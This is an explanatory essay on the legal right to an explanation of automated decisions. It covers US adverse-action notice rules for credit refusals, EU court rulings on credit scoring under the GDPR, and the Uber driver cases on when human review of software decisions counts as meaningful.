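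The applicant's ability to contest the decision suffers more. Suppose again that the applicant has repaid the debt and should have scored 7. They would probably notice the error if the letter listed debt, but if it mentioned only income, they would try to earn more money when they already qualified for the loan. The lender would still have accurately reported the factor on which they trailed.

Under the first comparison, the reasons can also change even if the applicant, the formula and the score of 4 stay the same. If the lender began advertising to students and the average credit history among its applicants fell to one year, history would no longer be a reason, and debt would top the list.

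### What the credit report adds

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), fills part of the gap. It applies when someone takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, and it binds employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. The lender must name the company that supplied the report. It must also say that this company did not make the decision and can't explain it, and tell the applicant about their right to a free copy of the report, as a compliance guide at regalert.today sets out.

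For the applicant with the repaid debt, the free copy of the credit report may be more useful than the lender's reasons. It would show the €10,000 as still owed, and an applicant who ordered the report and read it carefully could dispute the error with the bureau, even if the lender's letter mentioned only income.

If the lender used a credit score along with the report, it must disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It may list a fifth if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person. These factors explain the score and may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing credit. For example, a bureau might lower someone's score for late payments, which the invented lender's formula does not use. The CFPB therefore holds that a lender does not satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors, or by saying only that it consulted a credit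 report.

The FCRA's protection depends on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. The lender does not have to send the FCRA notice for information that the applicant supplied or that it already had on file. Applicants may therefore find it harder to discover an error in the lender's own records than one in a credit bureau's.

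### Complex models and the sample checklist

Both accepted comparisons require a separate score for each factor, which the loan formula provides. The 5,101-parameter network from the first section has no such scores, so there are no "points for debt" to compare with an average. The lender has to estimate how much each feature contributed, for instance with Shapley values, which divide an output among the features behind it.

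The CFPB's 2022 circular addressed the use of models so complex that lenders could not accurately identify their reasons for refusing credit. It said that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons and may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from doing so, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote adds that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders that rely on these methods must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

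The circular is stricter than either the Houston or the Wisconsin ruling. A lender may not use a model to refuse even a small loan if the model can't produce accurate reasons. But the Bureau did not say how close an approximation has to be.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that lenders can adapt. One has a checklist of 23 reasons and a blank line for others, as the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders may not simply tick the closest reason. If the true reason is not on the list, they must change the form or write the reason in.

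Its examples show how specific it wanted lenders to be. If a model marks an applicant down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague as well, and the letter may have to give the type of shop, its location or the goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits partly because they used merchants such as pawn shops and night clubs.

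Even the invented lender's letter could fail this standard. Its formula doesn't consider how much the applicant asked to borrow, so the stock phrase "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be wrong, although it looks close enough.

Industry lawyers objected in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) that the Bureau was demanding more detail about alternative data, such as shopping records, than its own form requires about credit-bureau data. They suspected a general push for more specific reasons than lenders had traditionally given. The complaint accurately describes the unequal treatment, but the Bureau had a reason for it. Most people know that debts and late payments affect their credit, but few would guess that where they shop does. Since the lender need not explain the connection,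 a vague label would leave them unable to work out why they were refused.

### What the Bureau withdrew in 2025

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in the Federal Register (2025): it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. The Bureau said much of its past guidance went beyond the statutes, but it did not cite either circular as an example. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", pending a review.

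The circulars set out how the Bureau read the law but had never been binding, and the law they quoted stayed in force. ECOA still requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complex models. The commentary requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored, and the notes to the sample forms forbid ticking the closest listed reason when the actual reason is not listed. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, told members of Congress in August 2026 that the duty to explain covers decisions made with AI.

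The withdrawal helped lenders mainly by lowering the risk that the Bureau would pursue them. The Bureau said it would give low priority to cases against companies that had not followed the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law, and refused applicants can sue. The worked examples about professions and shops have lost their official standing, though a court could reach the same results from the regulation's text.

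The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. In July, the columnist Liput (2026) wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the Bureau had issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May. Liput may have meant the 2022 circular, which has nearly the same number and the same message. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) was still citing the 2022 circular in August.

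A more certain change came in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule ends the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and adds conditions for lending programmes aimed at particular groups. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but an applicant who learns that a lender counted their profession or neighbourhood against them may now find it harder to argue that the factor is unlawful because of whom it excludes. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court.

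### Whether the notices help

The senators made predictions in 1976, and the CFPB largely repeated them. Neither of its circulars gives figures on how many refused applicants go on to correct an error or obtain credit. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because applicants who study the letter and order their credit report may be those who would have sorted out their finances anyway. Measuring the letter's effect would require comparing similar applicants who received different letters.

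Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, a paper mostly about European credit scoring, share the senators' hopes. They also argue that explanations matter most when an outcome conflicts with what a person already believed. This fits the applicant who repaid the debt and then sees "debt" in the letter, but it fits less well when the reason given is "income", since most people can believe that a lender wanted a higher income.

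To correct an error, the applicant also has to order the credit report, spot the mistake, dispute it and apply again. Appeals were rare in the UnitedHealth case, and although health insurance is a different setting, that is a reason not to assume that people use a remedy just because a letter mentions it.

Critics most often say that the letters give too little detail. A letter that only names a factor doesn't show applicants what figure the lender used or how far they fell short. The CFPB answers that long lists don't help, and the apartment-price experiments in the first section give this some support. But that is a reason to avoid listing more factors, and lenders could still give the figure for each one. Writing "debt: €10,000" instead of "debt" would add only one number, the one that would expose the mistake. Colorado will require something like this from January 2027, when banks must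 show customers the data behind an AI-assisted refusal and let them correct it (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

Another complaint is that lenders never have to justify the factors they use. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would include the main reasons for the rule, whereas under Regulation B a lender can just give "age of automobile" as its reason. The usual reply is that the notice was meant to work alongside other safeguards, since ECOA separately forbids discrimination and regulators can ask a lender to justify its model. That reply is weaker now that the effects test has ended. It also doesn't address the complaint of an applicant who thinks a factor is arbitrary rather than discriminatory.

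Lenders have the opposite worry, that the duty will keep them from using more accurate models, which might approve people with little credit history whom a simple formula would reject. Bauer and colleagues take this possibility seriously and ask whether regulators should restrict opaque systems even when these clearly predict better. In practice the duty is probably less of an obstacle than the 2022 circular suggested. A lender needs to give only a few short phrases, it can choose between methods of deriving them, and applicants can't check the result. If an approximation of the network wrongly identifies income as the reason for a refusal that was due to debt, the letter will look as plausible as a correct one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce the explanations. With access to the model, such a body could run the application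 again without the debt to check the lender's stated reason.

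## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what European data protection law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to afford it. The customer, whom the courts call CK, asked how the credit agency had reached that result. The agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit.

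Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK a proper explanation. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It lost in October 2019 but still told her nothing new. In January 2020 the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, refused to act because it thought the agency had disclosed enough. CK challenged that refusal before Vienna's administrative court, which then had to decide exactly what to make the agency disclose. In February 2022 the court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

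### The provisions and their forerunners

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

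Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for information. All three use the same words to require the company to disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

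Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital does not create a duty by itself.

Most of these rules are older than the GDPR. A French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). It also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the French restriction to automated decisions in general and entitled people to know the "logic involved" in them. Few people used these rights, and "logic involved" still had little settled meaning when the GDPR repeated the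 phrase.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. They relied on its phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's input features relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

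Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that the law contained only a right to be informed about a system in general. They noted that the binding list of safeguards in Article 22 leaves out explanations. The European Parliament had proposed including one, but the final text mentioned it only in the recital. A company must also give the information under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it should mean the same thing, even though people can invoke it after a decision.

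Selbst and Powles focus on the word "meaningful". Information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should at least enable them to use their other GDPR rights. Nobody can sensibly contest a decision without knowing its grounds. On this reading, the recital did not need to be binding, because it only confirmed what the binding text already required.

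Wachter and colleagues had the stronger argument about the drafting history, since legislators who move a right out of the binding text presumably do so for a reason. But their reading left people with a right to contest decisions and no way to find out what to contest. Other scholars doubted that it mattered much whether people had a right to an explanation. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, recalls Edwards and Veale's warning of a "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy but it gives them no real protection.

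The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Under these guidelines, companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but need not explain the algorithm in full.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

CK's case raised a difficulty that had to be resolved first, because the phone operator had refused her, not the agency. The CJEU paused her case while it dealt with the same problem in a German one, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first ruling in which the Court interpreted Article 22.

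A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the refusal of a loan based on an outside agency's score. Suppose an agency had calculated the invented loan applicant's score of 4, and the lender refused everyone below 6. The lender couldn't explain the score because it doesn't know the formula, and the agency, which does, would say it had made no decision to explain. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a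 score.

This applies only if the client "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role. The ruling would not cover an agency whose clients treat its score as a minor factor.

The Court also settled a dispute among scholars by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. Mike describes this as the majority view, with a minority holding that the person had to object. Companies therefore need one of the three exceptions before they start, and credit agencies may struggle to find one. A lender can argue that it needs automated decisions to conclude loan contracts, but an agency normally has no contract with the people it scores.

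### What the Court required in CK's case

The Vienna court had asked what makes information "meaningful". The CJEU compared the GDPR's language versions, which are all equally binding. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words meaning "useful", the Romanian "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish "significant", while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. To interpret "logic", it drew on the Czech and Polish versions, whose words translate as "procedure" and "principles".

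The Court concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. It based this right on Article 15, interpreted with the help of Recital 71. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and it largely removes the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Wachter and colleagues were correct that Article 22 itself contains no such right, but this no longer matters for someone in CK's position, who can rely on Article 15.

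The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" mattered for CK because the account she had received didn't match what had happened to her. If equal weighting produced a very good score, some other calculation must have led the operator to turn her away. The Court said that she could demand the profile the operator had actually received, and that the agency had to explain how it had produced that profile.

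An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the agency hand over information including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It did not forbid companies from also disclosing a formula. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, a position the American CFPB had also taken in its 2022 circular on credit refusals.

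The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* gives the example of a customer who learns that she would have got her phone contract if she had had one fewer credit card. The commentary distinguishes this counterfactual explanation from information about how the agency computes the score, which the expert seems to have had in mind. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough in CK's case.

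The CJEU said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly until they understand the reasons for it. Courts can therefore judge a doubtful explanation by whether it helps the person do this. Advice that helps only with recourse, such as what to change to get a different decision, does not serve that main purpose.

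The judgment gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The expert had wanted CK to receive a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test its explanation. The Vienna court feared that companies could otherwise give false explanations without anyone noticing. The CJEU replied that people can check their own data through the general right of access in Article 15, but it did not say that they must be able to recalculate the result. A false explanation is unlawful, but anyone who suspects one must persuade an authority or a court to investigate. In Houston, by contrast, Judge Smith cared most about whether teachers could test their scores.

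### Two answers to the refused applicant

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU, its website refuses the applicant automatically, and the applicant asks why. The following answer would not meet the Court's test:

> Your application did not meet our criteria. We use personal data, including income, debt and credit history, in a recognised statistical procedure that takes account of all relevant factors. Further details are a trade secret.

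The letter lists all three features, but the applicant can't tell what the lender did with them. One paragraph in the English text of the judgment could be read as allowing such a letter, since it says only that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, because a list of data does not describe a procedure. Sweden's data protection authority took a similar view in March 2022, when it fined the payment company Klarna over a privacy notice that listed types of data. According to Mike, the authority expected Klarna also to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal.

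This answer should pass:

> We refused your application because you scored 4 points and we lend to people who score 6 or more. A computer program calculated the score, and no employee reviewed it. The program used three items. You told us that your income is €30,000, and a credit bureau told us that you owe €10,000 and have one year of credit history. Every €10,000 of income adds two points, every €10,000 of debt takes away three, and every year of credit history adds one. With no debt, you would have scored 7 and we would have approved the loan. With an income of €40,000 and the same debt, you would have scored 6, which is also enough. We used this score only for this application and have not passed it on. If a figure is wrong, or you disagree with our decision for another reason, you can write to us, and an employee who can change the decision will look at your application again.

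An applicant who repaid the €10,000 last year would spot the mistake in the second paragraph and learn from the third that they were refused the loan because of it. The American letter in the previous section could lawfully have contained only the word "income". A European lender could try something similar by writing only that an income of €40,000 would have been enough. This would be true and would show how different data would have changed the result, but it should not satisfy European law because it doesn't reveal that the lender used a debt figure.

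The three-term formula is simple enough to include in the letter, and the Court objected to complex formulas. Sending the applicant the network's 5,101 parameters would not help them understand the decision, but the lender could rerun the network with the debt set to zero and report the result.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country may not fix the result in advance. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but not so far that a person can be refused all information.

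A company that thinks an explanation would expose a secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would include other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would have.

Under this procedure the company may keep using a secret score, which Smith's reasoning in Houston would not have allowed. But an outsider does see how the score works, and that did not happen in Wisconsin. The person may still receive an edited account, and Mike notes that selective disclosure can make the right less useful to someone looking for bias or errors.

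Companies also need to keep less secret than they often claim. If the lender tells an applicant that they would have scored 7 without their €10,000 debt, it reveals the weight of debt in the loan formula, since removing the debt raises the score by 3. But the lender could leave out the scores and say only that it would have approved the loan without the debt. That reveals much less about the formula, and an applicant with a wrong debt figure would still know what to contest. With a complex model, a few such explanations reveal even less, because they give little information about how the model treats anyone else.

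### How Austrian authorities and courts have applied the judgment

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to settle what the agency must tell CK. Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, sent a circular about it to the trade body for credit agencies.

Another Austrian complaint had been waiting for the judgment. It began in 2018, when a man asked a credit agency what it did with his data and received a three-page reply. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (Federal Administrative Court) paused the case in order W108 2230691-1 (2024), which records the agency's defence. The agency denied making automated decisions and said it currently held no score for him, though it had previously given clients a rating of 2.02. It named income, payment behaviour and line of work as the main influences, and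 mentioned that it assumed a higher risk of default for young people. It said any further detail about the weighting was a trade secret.

The court ruled against the agency on 28 May 2025, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reported. The agency's claim of secrecy failed because it had not said which information was secret and had not submitted that information to the court despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure it had applied to the man's data. It also found the agency's stated purposes, such as "providing credit information", too vague to show which data it used for what.

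That September the authority decided a case against KSV1870, another Austrian credit agency, whose automated rating had kept a customer from getting an energy contract. According to noyb (2025), the campaign group behind the complaint, the authority found the rating unlawful and barred the agency from making such checks on this customer without consent. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the energy supplier could continue its automated decisions under the contract exception, provided it explained them in terms an average person would understand and offered human review. The two outcomes show that, after the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can be subject to Article 22 without being able to use the exception open to its clients.

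Later rulings have narrowed who can use the right. In a case decided on 11 June 2026, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating, apparently to decide whether he could pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court held that the credit agency owed him an explanation because its scores are generally decisive for its clients. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned this ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had based a decision about the man on his score, and it held that the mere possibility of such a decision was not enough (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

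Article 15 does not have to be read this way. It requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, which leaves room for a wider duty. Mike cites research by Metikoš and Ausloos showing that national courts have disagreed on this point. The narrow reading also creates a problem for the people being scored. If a shop offers a customer only payment in advance, the customer may not know that a score was the reason, and needs information from the agency to find out.

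### The German courts and the problem of proof

A German regional court had eased this problem a year earlier. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a series of banks had refused a woman consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. The court required her to show that each bank had turned down a specific application. But it presumed that the banks had relied on the agency's scores, since they had paid for them, and left it to the agency to prove otherwise. This seems a sensible division of the burden of proof, because the agency, unlike the applicant, can ask its clients what they did with a score.

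The Bayreuth court was also unusually precise about what the explanation must contain. A 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed agencies to treat their algorithms and weights as trade secrets, but the regional judges held that it no longer prevented such an explanation. For every item of data that went into a score, the agency had to state what the score would have been without it. The loan applicant would learn that the score of 4 would have been −2 without the income, 7 without the debt and 3 without the credit history.

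Leaving out one item at a time can mislead when any one of several items is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a model subtracts two points from anyone with at least one late payment, and a file lists three late payments. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so none would appear to matter. The court anticipated this and told the agency to group such items and state the score without the whole group. It also awarded the woman €3,000 in damages, but rejected most of her other claims, including a request to stop the agency from calculating her scores purely by computer.

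Higher courts in Bavaria have been stricter about proof. In June 2025, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that an abstract risk that a score influenced someone is not enough to bring the score under Article 22. Three weeks later, OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) reached the same view and would not stop an agency from scoring a person who had not identified a decision based largely on the score. Both were preliminary orders, in which an appeal court tells the parties how it expects to rule. They are compatible with Bayreuth's demand for a specific refusal, but make it harder to presume that the score caused that refusal.

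The position is simpler when one company both calculates the result and makes the decision. On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give customers meaningful information about automated refusals of credit cards, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Such a company can't claim that another company made the decision, though it can still claim that one of its employees did. The agency in Bayreuth made a similar argument when it told the court that its contracts forbade clients to process its scores automatically. The judges were not persuaded, because they thought it would be highly unusual for a bank that handles small loans in bulk to have someone reconsider an applicant with a bad score.

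## The Uber drivers: when a decision counts as automated

Like the credit agency in Bayreuth, Uber has argued in court that people, not software, made its decisions. The company had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached that conclusion. If Uber's employees had really made the decision, it was not solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and Uber did not have to explain its software. An Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account of its human review in March 2021, but a higher court rejected most of it in April 2023.

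### What the drivers asked for in 2021

The drivers, most of them British, brought two cases against Uber and one against Ola, a similar company. They had the support of a union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' access to their data. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that two of the cases were partly about employment. The drivers wanted to show how closely the apps controlled them, to help prove that they were employees.

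The Amsterdam District Court granted little of what the drivers asked for. It held that they had not shown that they were significantly affected by Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, or by Ola's earnings profiles, trip allocation and system for detecting irregularities. The exception was Ola's practice of automatically deducting money from a driver when its system classified a ride as invalid. The court told Ola to give drivers the main criteria for these deductions and the role each played, so that they could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful.

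In the case about the four closed accounts, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud to a risk team, which then decided. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven. The court therefore found that the decisions were not solely automated and refused the drivers an explanation, without examining what the team did.

Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that the union and Worker Info Exchange objected to drivers having to prove a decision was automated before they could demand transparency. This is a serious difficulty because the company holds nearly all the evidence about who decided. In April 2021 the district court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and pay them more than €100,000, but according to UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong?* (2021), this was a default judgment, given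 because Uber had not contested the case.

### Why the appeal court found the review symbolic

On appeal, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. It said internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not satisfied, because Uber did not explain how these employees had influenced the decisions.

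The court saw no evidence that the Kraków team had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the team's employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*.

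The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview is good evidence that someone heard the driver's side, but it doesn't show that the interviewer could overrule the software. Uber's message to this driver did at least describe the behaviour behind the accusation, while its messages to the other three mentioned fraud without giving details.

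The appeal court also disagreed with the district court about pay and the allocation of work. Uber's pricing system applies to every trip, so the judges looked at the effect of its decisions taken together. A driver might ignore an automated pay cut of 50 cents on one trip, but over 20 trips a day and 250 working days it would add up to €2,500. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set prices and match drivers with passengers, and Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

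In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an annotation of the rulings, the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) writes that the companies had to name the factors they considered and give their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies pleaded trade secrecy, but the court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. The CJEU took the same position in 2025.

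The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

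### The €825 million fine

The drivers in Amsterdam had to examine what Uber's reviewers did. In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority found that there had been no reviewers. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. The only larger fine under the GDPR is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board.

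Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for instance for apparently taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority says they closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped both violations.

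Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent closures. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently by software alone, which would suggest that it once did. The appeal will have to settle this factual disagreement, but it matters less for the temporary suspensions. Uber's main defence of those seems to be that they were short, although a driver earns nothing through the app while suspended.

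Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4 per cent of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and PPC Land calculates that the fine is a little under half of that.

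Another case concerns pay. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a claim, made on behalf of drivers in seven countries, that Uber sets their pay and allocates rides without human involvement. The foundation's economists estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of the lawsuit.

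### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under European guidelines from 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the reviewer must also not "routinely apply" the model's outputs. The Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, adds that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. To do that, they need access to the evidence and enough time to examine it.

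Suppose an employee of the invented lender reviews every refusal before the letter goes out. The employee has authority only if they can approve an applicant who scored 4 without getting into trouble. UnitedHealth's staff had little such authority, because they had to keep close to the software's predictions. Competence means knowing what the formula leaves out and when it is likely to mislead.

The case of the applicant who repaid the €10,000 debt shows why a reviewer needs evidence. If the employee's screen shows only "score 4, refuse", there is nothing to review. If it shows the income, debt and credit history, the employee can redo the sum, but will get 4 again. The employee will find the mistake only by asking the credit bureau or the applicant whether the debt still exists. Someone who handles 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is enough for the sum but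 probably not for a phone call. This is also why it mattered that nobody in Kraków had spoken to the drivers. A driver accused of taking a detour may know about a road closure that is missing from the software's data.

Now suppose the employee confirms 995 of every 1,000 refusals. That rate suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because the employee may have caught every mistake if only five refusals were wrong, but missed at least 95 if 100 were. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) rightly calls persistent agreement with a model, even after a warning that its prediction is uncertain, only "consistent with" rubber-stamping. A regulator could find out more by adding files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

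The same paper recommends that reviewers record their decisions and their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model, though it adds that researchers still need to study which kinds of record improve decisions. Recorded reasons would have helped in Uber's case, because the company could not show what its employees had contributed. However, a written reason does not prove that an employee considered the case, since the employee can paste the same sentence into every file.

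*Some HCI Priorities* points out that meaningful human input becomes very difficult if an organisation has good grounds to expect its software to outperform people. Employees who often overruled the software would make the results worse, but if they sensibly deferred to it, they would appear to be merely approving its decisions. It therefore seems better to judge a review by whether the employee could obtain information the software lacked and act on it than by how often they overruled the software.

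### How a token reviewer can remove the duty to explain

A platform that lets software close drivers' accounts on its own must meet the conditions of Article 22 and explain the logic to the drivers. It could claim that neither duty applies if it paid an employee €24 an hour, or 20 cents a case, to click "confirm" on 120 closures an hour.

The 2023 ruling shows that this claim can fail in court, but only if someone brings a case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The appeal court eased this problem by expecting Uber to back up its account of the review. Many people would not bring a case at all. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

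The incentive also exists outside the EU. Many other jurisdictions have proposed or passed similar restrictions on solely automated decisions, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Britain's current law applies its safeguards only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", and *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that formally including a reviewer may be enough to avoid them.

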